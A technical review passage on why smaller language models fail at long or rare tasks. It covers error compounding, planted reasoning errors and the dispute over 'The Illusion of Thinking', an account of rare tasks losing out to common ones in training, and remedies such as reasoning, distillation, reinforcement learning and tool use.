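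A different experiment with the same ledger tested what happens to a single wrong value. The 8-billion-parameter model had numbered 8,000 records without an error. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's last answer, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, it recovered within two steps, again in all 20 runs. But the model hadn't made any new errors in the first case, because it added 1 correctly every time. By the definition of step accuracy above, it scored 100%. Carrying an error forward and making fresh errors are therefore separate problems. (The counting was also fragile in another way: a block of irrelevant text before each record made it fail in all 20 runs.)

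Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that it looked like the cause of 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because an agent can also get stuck when it can't find a better approach.

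### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

Larger models did resist planted errors better in another experiment. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, the solution contained a wrong calculation. For example, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more, and gives away half, and the altered solution says that 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini accepted the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash noted a typo in the partial solution and worked out the correct value.

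Each model tried 100 problems in both versions. These are the results for the models with published parameter counts:

| Model | Parameters | Correct beginning | Beginning with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% |
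| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 98% | 92% |

Nearly all the small models scored well when given a correct beginning, so they could do the sums, but they could not or did not check a line they had been given. Robustness rises steeply between 3 and about 100 billion parameters, with no sign of a further gain above that. Aravindan and Kejriwal report a steady improvement for each tenfold increase in size, but their trend line includes guessed sizes for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

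Other alterations did much less harm. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered even the 3-billion-parameter model's score by only 6 points. Inserting a claim that the problem's author believed a false equation lowered scores by an average of 3 points. Changing the units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, reduced them by an average of about 9 points, but some of that drop came from how the answers were marked. For example, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds, which equals the reference answer of 160 minutes, although the question had asked for minutes.

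The contrast with self-conditioning arises partly because success was defined differently in the two experiments. Aravindan and Kejriwal required the right final answer, so a model had to notice the error and undo it. Sinha and colleagues checked only whether the next addition was right. A model that accepts a wrong number and calculates correctly from there would fail Aravindan and Kejriwal's test but pass Sinha's. Larger models could well be better at noticing errors and still be prone to copying a pattern of them.

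The tasks also differ in how easily a model can check for errors. One addition is enough to show that 42 + 14 isn't 54, but checking the total at turn 60 means adding up sixty values again. The models in *Fragile Thoughts* could write at any length before answering, while the models most affected by self-conditioning had to answer at once. Dozens of errors in a row also form a pattern, which a single error in a short solution does not. Nobody seems to have planted a single wrong total in the running sum and tested several sizes of one model family, with and without room for reasoning. Such an experiment would help to show which of these differences matters.

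### How many steps fit into one answer

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning tokens, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the larger Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, got beyond six words, so the extra parameters didn't make up for the lack of written reasoning. These are the results for four models that reasoned first. The last column is the step accuracy that each result would require if the error rate were constant and errors were independent.

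| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet the implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The ranking of the middle models is uncertain because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 attempts. Performance also depends on how the work is divided. When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed and varied the number per turn, Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with turns of intermediate length.

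The six-word limit may not last. In theory, a Transformer can add a list of numbers without writing anything down, because the additions don't have to happen in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with multiplication of small grids of numbers (2 × 2 matrices), which is thought to require working in sequence. Without reasoning tokens, models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices. As in the earlier test, reasoning substantially increased the number they could handle.

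These figures are all for 2025 models, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the frontier models of 2026. Newer benchmarks are broader. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write programs that simulate machines, some with up to 13 stages that have to trigger one another. Several models produced code that ran, at least after repairs, but the simulated machines didn't work properly. The model often has to design the machine as well, so its failures could come from planning as easily as from execution.

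### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Some researchers take failure on long tasks as evidence that models can't really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

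On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain length. Near that point, the models also began using fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues considered this significant because following a method should be easier than finding one. They concluded that these models fail to develop a general ability to solve problems and have trouble following logical steps.

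*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the test. Models sometimes stopped listing moves on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. The River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a three-person boat, yet the models got zero for not solving those versions. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

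The objection about River Crossing is decisive for the impossible versions, but the others are weaker. By Lawsen's own count of about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 disks would fit into the 64,000 tokens allowed, yet most models collapsed before nine disks. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but not that it can follow the method for hundreds of moves. Lawsen also acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

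Sinha and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The models begin correctly and continue correctly for many moves, so they have a plan, and they fail because they eventually slip while carrying it out. If so, supplying the method shouldn't help, because the method was never what they lacked. A sudden collapse is also what compounding would produce, since each extra disk doubles the number of moves:

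| Disks | Moves | Perfect runs at 99% step accuracy | Perfect runs at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

With 25 attempts per puzzle, a true success rate of 0.6% would usually show up as zero. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle only about three more disks before its success rate falls to the same level, so even a large improvement would look small on this test.

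Later work supports this account for the Tower of Hanoi. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels scrambled to prevent them from reciting a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B solved a seven-disk puzzle correctly up to move 22, then made an invalid move by putting disk 5 on disk 3. It kept listing invalid moves for another 40 turns and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves.

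The two sides disagree partly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include carrying out a known procedure, and Sinha and colleagues don't. Both accept that the models of 2025 couldn't follow a simple procedure indefinitely. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzles to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It refers to reasoning failure, but describes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi as errors compounding until the solution is longer than the model can keep track of. The distinction matters because a model that slips while carrying out a plan can use a program or have someone check its steps, while a model with no plan needs a different remedy. *LEAD* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish the two. It supplies the strategy and requires the model to write down the position after every move, so a tester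 can see whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

Compounding errors don't account for everything Shojaee and colleagues found. If slips were random and equally likely at each move, the first should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Random slips also wouldn't make models think less as the puzzle got harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs too, typically after about four moves, although the solution takes only 11. It completed the 31 moves for five disks almost every time, so length wasn't the problem. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. If so, the model may never have learned a method for solving that puzzle.

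## Why larger models learn what smaller ones do not

If models fail at River Crossing because the puzzle is rare on the web, rarity may explain other failures too. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions, developed that idea into a general account. They argue that small models fail to learn rare or complex tasks in the training text because common, simple tasks take up the available parameters. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* notes that this goes beyond the usual view that larger models just learn faster. A small model might never learn some tasks from a given mixture of text, however long it trains.

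### The gap that more text doesn't close

The argument starts from the scaling laws. A common form splits the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. The other symbols are fitted constants. With unlimited text the last term disappears, but the middle one stays, so each model has a minimum loss that more text can't reduce. This minimum is higher for smaller models. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which assumes ample text, a model with 100 million parameters levels off at a loss of about 2.83 and one with a billion at about 2.38. A small model can still do better than a larger one that was trained on too little text, as LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3.

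Since the loss is an average over tokens, a larger model with a lower loss must predict at least some text better. Huang and colleagues infer that it has learned a part of the training text that the smaller model never will. That doesn't quite follow, because the larger model could also be slightly better on every token, without there being any single task that the smaller model fails to learn. The scaling laws are also curves fitted to finite training runs. To see what a small model fails to learn, Huang and colleagues built a much simpler system.

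### Which features a narrow network keeps

The system is a network that learns up to 32 prediction tasks at once. It compresses 1,024 input numbers into w numbers, where w is its width, then calculates the answer to the task it has been given. The network is linear, so it only multiplies by weights and adds. Each task depends on several features, which are combinations of the inputs, and no two tasks share a feature.

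A feature's importance is the amount by which the loss on its task falls once the network has it. Its utility also takes into account how often the task comes up:

utility = task frequency × feature importance

Keeping a feature lowers the average loss by its utility, and each feature takes up one unit of width. The network of width w with the lowest average loss therefore keeps the w features with the highest utility and drops the rest.

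Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training examples and a rare one 5%, and the j-th feature of each has importance 1/j². The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks it fifth overall. The table shows what networks of different widths learn. It gives average loss as a share of the loss with no features, and progress on each task as the share of that task's loss that the network has removed.

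| Width | Average loss left | Progress on the common task | Progress on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 0% |
| 2 | 28% | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 21% | 83% | 0% |
| 4 | 18% | 87% | 0% |
| 5 | 15% | 87% | 61% |
| 6 | 12% | 89% | 61% |

The average loss falls smoothly across widths, but the rare task shows no progress through width 4 and then jumps to 61% at width 5. Anyone who tracked only the average would miss this threshold. Improvement after the jump is slow because the rare task's second feature is not learned until width 10.

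A network of width 1 could learn the rare task's first feature if it trained only on that task. When it trains on both tasks, it misses the feature because using its only unit for the common task reduces the loss more. The threshold therefore depends on the mix of training examples. If the rare task made up 15% of them instead of 5%, networks would start to learn it at width 3.

The order in which a network learns tasks depends on how important each task's features are, as well as how often the task appears. Suppose one task makes up 5% of the examples and has a single feature of importance 1, while another makes up 8% and has four features of importance 0.25 each. Multiplying frequency by importance gives the first task's feature a utility of 0.05 and each of the second's a utility of 0.02, so the network learns the rarer, simpler task first.

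Trained networks behaved as the rule predicts. In one test, each of the 32 tasks had a single feature, so the nth most common task should need a width of n. The observed widths matched, apart from small differences due to which widths Huang and colleagues tried. They also trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times as long as before, and the tasks that hadn't fitted still didn't fit.

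### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes the end point of training. Huang and colleagues also explain how a narrow network reaches that point, through what they call interference.

In the simplest case, a network has one unit and two tasks that pull it in directions at right angles. Let θ be the angle by which the unit has turned away from the common task's feature and towards the rare one's. A rare example increases θ and a common one reduces it. When θ is small, a run of G common examples leaves

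θ after the run ≈ θ before × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. If η is 0.01, 10 common examples leave 82% of what the unit had learned about the rare task, and 100 leave 14%. By the time the next rare example arrives, the unit is almost back where it started. With two units, one can settle on each task.

Once a wide network has nearly mastered the common tasks, training on them is also less likely to overwrite what it learns about a rare one. Common tasks change the weights only while the network still makes errors on them, and the size of their gradient is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining loss. Cutting that loss to a hundredth therefore cuts the maximum gradient to a tenth.

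Huang and colleagues tested this by changing only the timing of the rare examples. They withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number stayed the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more. A narrow network learned something from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while a wide one kept enough to build on. Interference therefore explains an effect of timing that the utility rule does not, since the rule depends only on frequency.

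### The test on language models

To test whether any of this happens in real language models, Huang and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open model family, with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary training text and mixed in two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies.

Both tasks used 100 random words, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words were followed by a third that meant "true" if the first value was smaller and "false" if not. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the modular addition task, the third word was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum reached 100. If the first two words stood for 70 and 45, the third was the word for 15. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. The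 models trained on half of them and were tested on the rest, so a model that had only memorised its examples would fail.

The frequencies ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. For the comparison task, each batch contained about 4.2 million tokens and training lasted about 50,000 batches, so a model saw only about 5,000 examples at the lowest frequency.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only the larger models got new pairs right, and only when the task was fairly frequent. They memorised the training pairs first and worked out the rule later, a delayed success called grokking. On the comparison task, a single direction inside a successful model encoded the hidden order of the words. Replacing a word's position along that direction with another word's changed the answer as expected 96% of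 the time, so the model was using the order rather than remembered pairs.

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss do equally well whatever their size. This held for the OLMo models at around 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, but not at one per batch. At that frequency, larger models did better on the task at the same loss on ordinary text, and the smaller ones stopped improving one after another. Larger models also did better at this frequency when runs used the same amount of computation. A threshold in loss may therefore be a good guide for common skills but a poor one for rare skills.

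The evidence for interference is less clear. The team measured how closely each training step's effect on a set of neurons matched the direction that would improve the comparison task, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. In the billion-parameter model, the part of the step due to ordinary text scored almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it scored 0.10 on average, with a spread of 0.09. The positive average is not evidence that ordinary text pushed the small model away from the task, so the case for interference depends on the swings from batch to batch, which were large enough to drown out the signal from the task itself. The test with gaps supports interference more directly, because models did worse when the same number of examples came in bursts every 100 batches than when they arrived steadily.

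The account has had only limited testing so far. Its mathematics covers a linear network with one feature per unit, but real networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions, so their thresholds could be softer. Researchers call this superposition, and The Decoder mentions an MIT team that bases its own explanation of scaling laws on it. The OLMo tests covered two artificial tasks, and the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. The runs of a million steps used only the linear network, so small models that stop improving within 50,000 steps might improve later.

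### Other explanations and what they predict

There are at least four other explanations for larger models' advantage. Each implies something different about which tasks need a large model and what would help a small one.

| Explanation | What determines the size a task needs | What should help a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between tasks | How rare and how complex the task is in the training text | More examples in training, evenly spread |
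| Skills learned in order of frequency | How rare the skill is | More examples in training |
| Number of layers | How many operations have to wait for an earlier result | Writing out the steps |
| Redundant circuits | How reliable each step has to be | Combining attempts whose errors are independent |
| Better use of examples in the prompt | How much the model has to infer from the examples | Explicit instructions |

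**Skills in order of frequency.** *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler account related to the competition account. It assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. ("Quantization" refers to these discrete skills, not to storing weights at lower precision.) If every skill needs the same number of parameters, a model twice as large has twice as many skills. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, so the extra skills of a larger model are rarer and lower the loss by less. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the removable part of the loss for a model with N parameters is proportional to 1/N^α, which is the familiar power law.

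For Pythia, an open model family, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083. Their model then implies that a skill used a tenth as often needs about 8 times as many parameters.

Michaud and colleagues showed that average loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills are learned abruptly. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks of varying frequency, and the networks learned each subtask abruptly at some size. The pattern was less clear in language models. For some tokens in Pythia's test text, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. They also concede that learning might simply be gradual, and that some of the sudden drops could be chance differences between training runs.

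The order in which a model learns skills may also depend on which skills build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned the parts of a task before the whole. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the frequency model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. A "Domino" model of learning fits published results better on that point, although it fails on others. If skills do build on one another, a model answering a question about revenue growth would have to learn to read a table row before it could learn much about comparing rows, however common such comparisons are.

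Extra parameters can't make up for missing examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the frequency model to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct text. Each skill needs a minimum number of examples, and repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

A Transformer passes text through its layers in order, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it writes a token. Larger models usually have more layers. If this difference explains why they learn tasks that smaller models don't, a task's difficulty should depend on how many operations it requires in sequence, and extra width or training examples shouldn't help beyond a certain point. Writing out intermediate results should help a great deal, because each written token starts another pass through the layers.

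Reasoning tokens had a large effect in Sinha and colleagues' tests, but two of the results don't fit the explanation that models have too few layers. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 failed to add more than a few numbers, although a Transformer could in theory add them in parallel. No model could multiply even two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications and four additions that mostly don't depend on one another. Dozens of layers should be enough for that. A better explanation is that the models never learned to do these calculations in one pass, perhaps because the text they were trained on usually shows the working.

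The OLMo test also separates the effect of depth from that of width. The four larger models all had 16 layers, so the differences among them can't be due to depth. A more abstract paper, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), works out when a model's performance settles towards a limit as layers, data and training steps grow without bound, and defines emergent intelligence in terms of that limit. This might help to distinguish good designs from bad ones, but it doesn't help to locate thresholds, such as the number of layers that a table question needs.

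**Redundant circuits.** A circuit is a group of connections in a network that does a particular job, such as adding two digits. Larger models may have several circuits for the same job, so the majority can still be right when one circuit is wrong. If three circuits are each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time. On a long task, that would raise the horizon from 14 steps to about 95. This explanation predicts the pattern in the running-total test, where small models could do a single step but were less reliable over many.

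Sinha and colleagues raised this possibility, and the small benefit they got from majority voting is only weak evidence against it. When a model answers without reasoning, all the samples come from the same calculation and differ only in the random choice of tokens at the end. If a circuit has added wrongly, most of the samples will contain the same mistake, so voting can remove the effects of random sampling but can't reproduce the benefit of separate circuits.

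*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that language models become more resistant to hardware faults as they grow if they are trained with those faults, but not if they are trained conventionally. This is indirect evidence that a larger model doesn't automatically have useful backups for everything. However, hardware faults are quite different from mistakes in addition, and ordinary training might still produce backups for common operations.

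**Better use of examples in the prompt.** Many tests show a model a few worked examples instead of explaining the task. If larger models learn more from these examples, part of a measured threshold is due to the prompt. The gap between small and large models should then shrink when the prompt gives full instructions, and bad examples should mislead larger models more than smaller ones. The second prediction agrees with the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found even in the largest models without reasoning. The evidence that size helps is mixed, since the benefit levelled off at 14 billion parameters in Akata and colleagues' test with curves.

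### Which explanations apply when the data is in the prompt

A table in the prompt gives a model the figures but not the skill of reading tables, which it has to learn in training. Competition between tasks could therefore explain why a small model fails even when the prompt contains the data. It would also explain why Tian and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model handled labelled tables much better than Markdown ones, which give the headings only once. If matching values to distant headings is of little use in training, a small model may not learn it well. However, long tables with distant headings may not be rare on the web, and the labelled format is easier to read anyway. Finding out how rare such tables are would require counting them in a model's training text.

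It is plausible that small models also fail to learn rare ways of using the context, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this in the OLMo experiment. Neither task supplied the hidden values of the 100 words in the prompt, so the models had to store them in their parameters. The tasks therefore required both parametric knowledge and a rule.

The account fits the Qwen3 results on ranking questions about tables, where accuracy rose steeply between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, as if the smallest model lacked something that the larger one had. It fits the running total less clearly, because most of the models got nearly every first step right and so had the skill in at least some form. However, a network in the linear system can also partly learn a task, as with the 61% in the example. A small model might have learned a version of "look up and add" that works for most numbers and fails for a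 few, in which case its errors should fall on the same numbers each time. If the cause is instead a lack of redundancy, the errors should be scattered. Rerunning the test with the same numbers in a different order would help distinguish the two explanations.

The distinction matters in practice because a model that never learned a skill may still have room for it, so further training can sometimes teach it. A model limited by its number of layers would instead need to write out more steps. To test the first possibility with the OLMo method, researchers could give the 100 words new values in every example, print those values in the prompt, and vary how often the task appears in training. If small models still needed far more frequent examples than large ones, competition between tasks would explain why they fail to use supplied data as well as why they fail to remember it.

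## What moves a threshold without a larger model

Switching to a larger model is only one way to fix a small model's wrong answer to a table question. The small model may also succeed if it writes out its working, gets further training, uses a program for the arithmetic, or receives a better-organized prompt. Some of these remedies need a fairly capable model and can make the smallest models worse.

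### Reasoning tokens and reinforcement learning

Writing out the working keeps intermediate results in the context, which let models add up much longer lists. On some tasks, though, reasoning helps larger models more, which widens the gap between them and small ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared models on a visual task with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the score of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 53.4 to 67.0. The 9-billion-parameter version scored only 51.0 with reasoning, below the larger model's score without it. Google's small Gemma 4 E4B went from 56.0 to 53.8, too small a change to mean much. In *WildTableBench*, too, reasoning helped only the two larger sizes.

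Developers use reinforcement learning to make a model's reasoning more useful. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, used this method on a 3-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They gave each problem the weight

w = e^(−γD)

where D measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. If the model fails every time, there is no success to reinforce, and if it always succeeds, there is little left to learn. Before each stage of training, Xu and colleagues removed the problems that the model always failed or always solved. This kind of training can turn occasional success into reliable success, but it has little to work with on a task the model never gets right.

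The training also needs answers that a program can check. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the training is only as useful as the problems and checks that go into it. A program can confirm a revenue growth figure, but it can't easily confirm that a summary of the annual report is fair.

Xu and colleagues also trained the model to reason more briefly by moving some of the reward from long correct solutions to short ones. If two correct solutions to a problem take 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong solutions still get no reward, so the model can't gain by giving a short wrong answer.

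Extra computation at the time of the question can help as well. In one test, VibeThinker-3B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, picked out five key claims from each, and judged whether each claim was right. A solution's vote then counted for

(share of its claims that passed)^5

so one rejected claim out of five cuts the weight of the vote to about a third, and two cut it to 8%. This raised the score on one mathematics contest, HMMT 2025, from 89.3 to 95.4. It raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only from 70.2 to 72.9, perhaps because checking a claim doesn't help much if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Writing 32 solutions with 3 billion parameters also takes about as much computation as writing one of the same length with 96 billion.

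### Learning from a larger model's answers

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that how well a student learns to reason from a teacher's written reasoning depends on the student's size. They trained students on 7,500 mathematics problems with solutions written either by a model that reasons at length or by one that gives short solutions, then averaged each student's scores over five mathematics tests.

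| Student | Trained on long reasoning | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Training on long reasoning starts to work better than training on short solutions somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, or between 3 and 8 billion in the Llama family. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 45.9 when trained on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short solutions, which was higher than its score with either kind alone.

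The table lacks the students' scores before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats the experiment and adds those scores. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse, so Li and colleagues were largely comparing how much damage each kind of training did. The students' developer had already trained them to follow instructions and solve problems, and the new examples may have overwritten some of that training.

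The number of training examples also matters. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's long solutions. With 8,000 examples, accuracy fell for every model family and size. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 dropped from 50% to 45%, but was well above its starting accuracy by 16,000 examples. The 1.5-billion version needed 32,000 to rise slightly above where it started. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 24% to about 6% and had recovered only to 15% after all 220,000. The smallest Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, started at 14% and ended at 11%.

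Luo and colleagues think that student models pick up the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason well. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which Qwen models reconsidered their work rose from under 5% to about 75%. On sums with 5 to 15 operations, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. More steps give more chances for error. Some of the drop may also occur because long answers hit the length limit before they reach a result.

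Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, give evidence for both explanations. They trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on teachers that ranged from long-winded to brief. Accuracy was higher with briefer teachers, mostly because more answers finished within the length limit. The students learned through a small add-on to their weights, and the researchers found the part of it tied to the long reasoning style. When they removed that part, words such as "wait" fell to at most a tenth of their earlier frequency and the students gave short, complete solutions, though in some of the models removing random parts of similar strength did nearly as much. Even without that part, the students' average accuracy didn't rise above what it had been before any training. The reasoning style was therefore easy to add and remove, but without a lasting gain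 in ability.

VibeThinker-3B shows that a model with 3 billion parameters can learn from long reasoning under better conditions. Its developers first trained it on a broad mixture of problems, with several solutions to each, and then on hard problems with solutions longer than 5,000 tokens. They then applied reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues also found that training on many long examples made later reinforcement learning more effective, though training on only a few could hinder it. The evidence for training on long reasoning is much weaker for models below about 1 billion parameters.

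### Training on the task itself

Distillation works better on tasks that the student does badly. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. They trained students on three fifths of each task's examples and tested them on the rest. With Qwen2.5 teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, training consistently helped on 11 of the 15 tasks.

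Several of these tasks put everything the model needs in the prompt. Student models got better at sorting a list of words and at tracking objects that people swap with one another. But at least some did worse than before training on questions about a small table of penguins, and the same happened on puzzles about the order of objects. Most of the results come from a single training run and a small test set, so the result on any one task is uncertain.

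Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that a much stronger teacher usually produced a student at least as good as a weaker teacher did. The stronger teacher helped mostly because it solved more of the training problems, which gave the student more correct solutions to learn from, and less because its reasoning was better.

Training a model on a task can considerably lower the threshold for that task, as when a 270-million-parameter OpenELM reached 46% on proofs by contradiction. The skill may not carry over to other tasks. The Qwen model specialised in mathematics, for example, failed most word problems once their numbers were in a large table.

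A developer could also train a model to use retrieved text. The training questions would come with several passages, some that answer the question and some that only mention the same names. The model would be rewarded for giving the answer a passage supports, and for declining when no passage answers the question. Without some unanswerable questions, it might learn to give an answer even when the passages don't support one. We can't tell from Pandey's results how much this training would help, given the doubts about the oracle passages. A fair comparison would test the same model before and after training, with sufficient context and on documents from an unfamiliar field.

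### Code and calculators

A model can use a calculator for arithmetic and a program for a whole chain of steps. A loop of a few lines adds two thousand numbers as reliably as two, so the horizon length for a running total no longer matters once the program is correct. The program still needs the right numbers as input.

In the tests with Janet's ducks, looking up wrong values would be enough to explain Qwen3 1.7B's low score on the largest table, according to the rough estimate for repeated lookups. If so, even a perfect calculator would have barely raised the score. A program that opens the table and selects Janet's row by name would help much more because it would also do the lookup.

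The model still has to write a program that works, which Llama 3.1 8B often failed to do in the test of statistical traps. Newer small models write far better programs, and further training can help, as TabCodeRL did on industrial tables. But running the code can't reveal a bad choice of calculation. A program that adds up both treatments' totals without adjusting for the size of the case will run without errors and rank the wrong treatment first.

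### Removing old history

In a task with many steps, the record of earlier steps can distract a model or lead it to repeat its mistakes. One remedy is to replace the record with a short summary of the current state. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 models in three simple games. The model had to delete items from a list until it matched a target, search a branching tree for a value, or cross a grid while avoiding holes. A program supplied the summary, so it was always correct and contained everything needed to choose the best next move.

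Averaged over the games, removing the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. These averages alone don't establish that small models need short contexts and large ones benefit from long ones.

Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer tasks so that every size started from a similar success rate, about 30% in two of the games and 75% in the grid. This left the larger models room to improve, but it also means that models of different sizes were not tested on identical tasks.

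The effect also varied between games. On the list game, every Qwen3 size and the Gemma 3 models did better without the history, while GPT-4o showed signs of doing worse. On the grid game, removing the history hurt performance on average, possibly because it helps a model to know where it came from. The summary was sufficient in principle, so a larger model that did worse without the history may have been using its earlier moves as examples of how to proceed. Outside simple games, no perfect summary is available, and a small model that has to write its own may leave out a figure it needs later.

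### Asking for shorter answers

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) identified 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five standard tests, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more. Hakim's explanation is that large models write too much and introduce mistakes as they do. When Hakim gave seven models the 115 problems again and asked for brief answers, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points. The large models overtook the small ones on two of the five tests.

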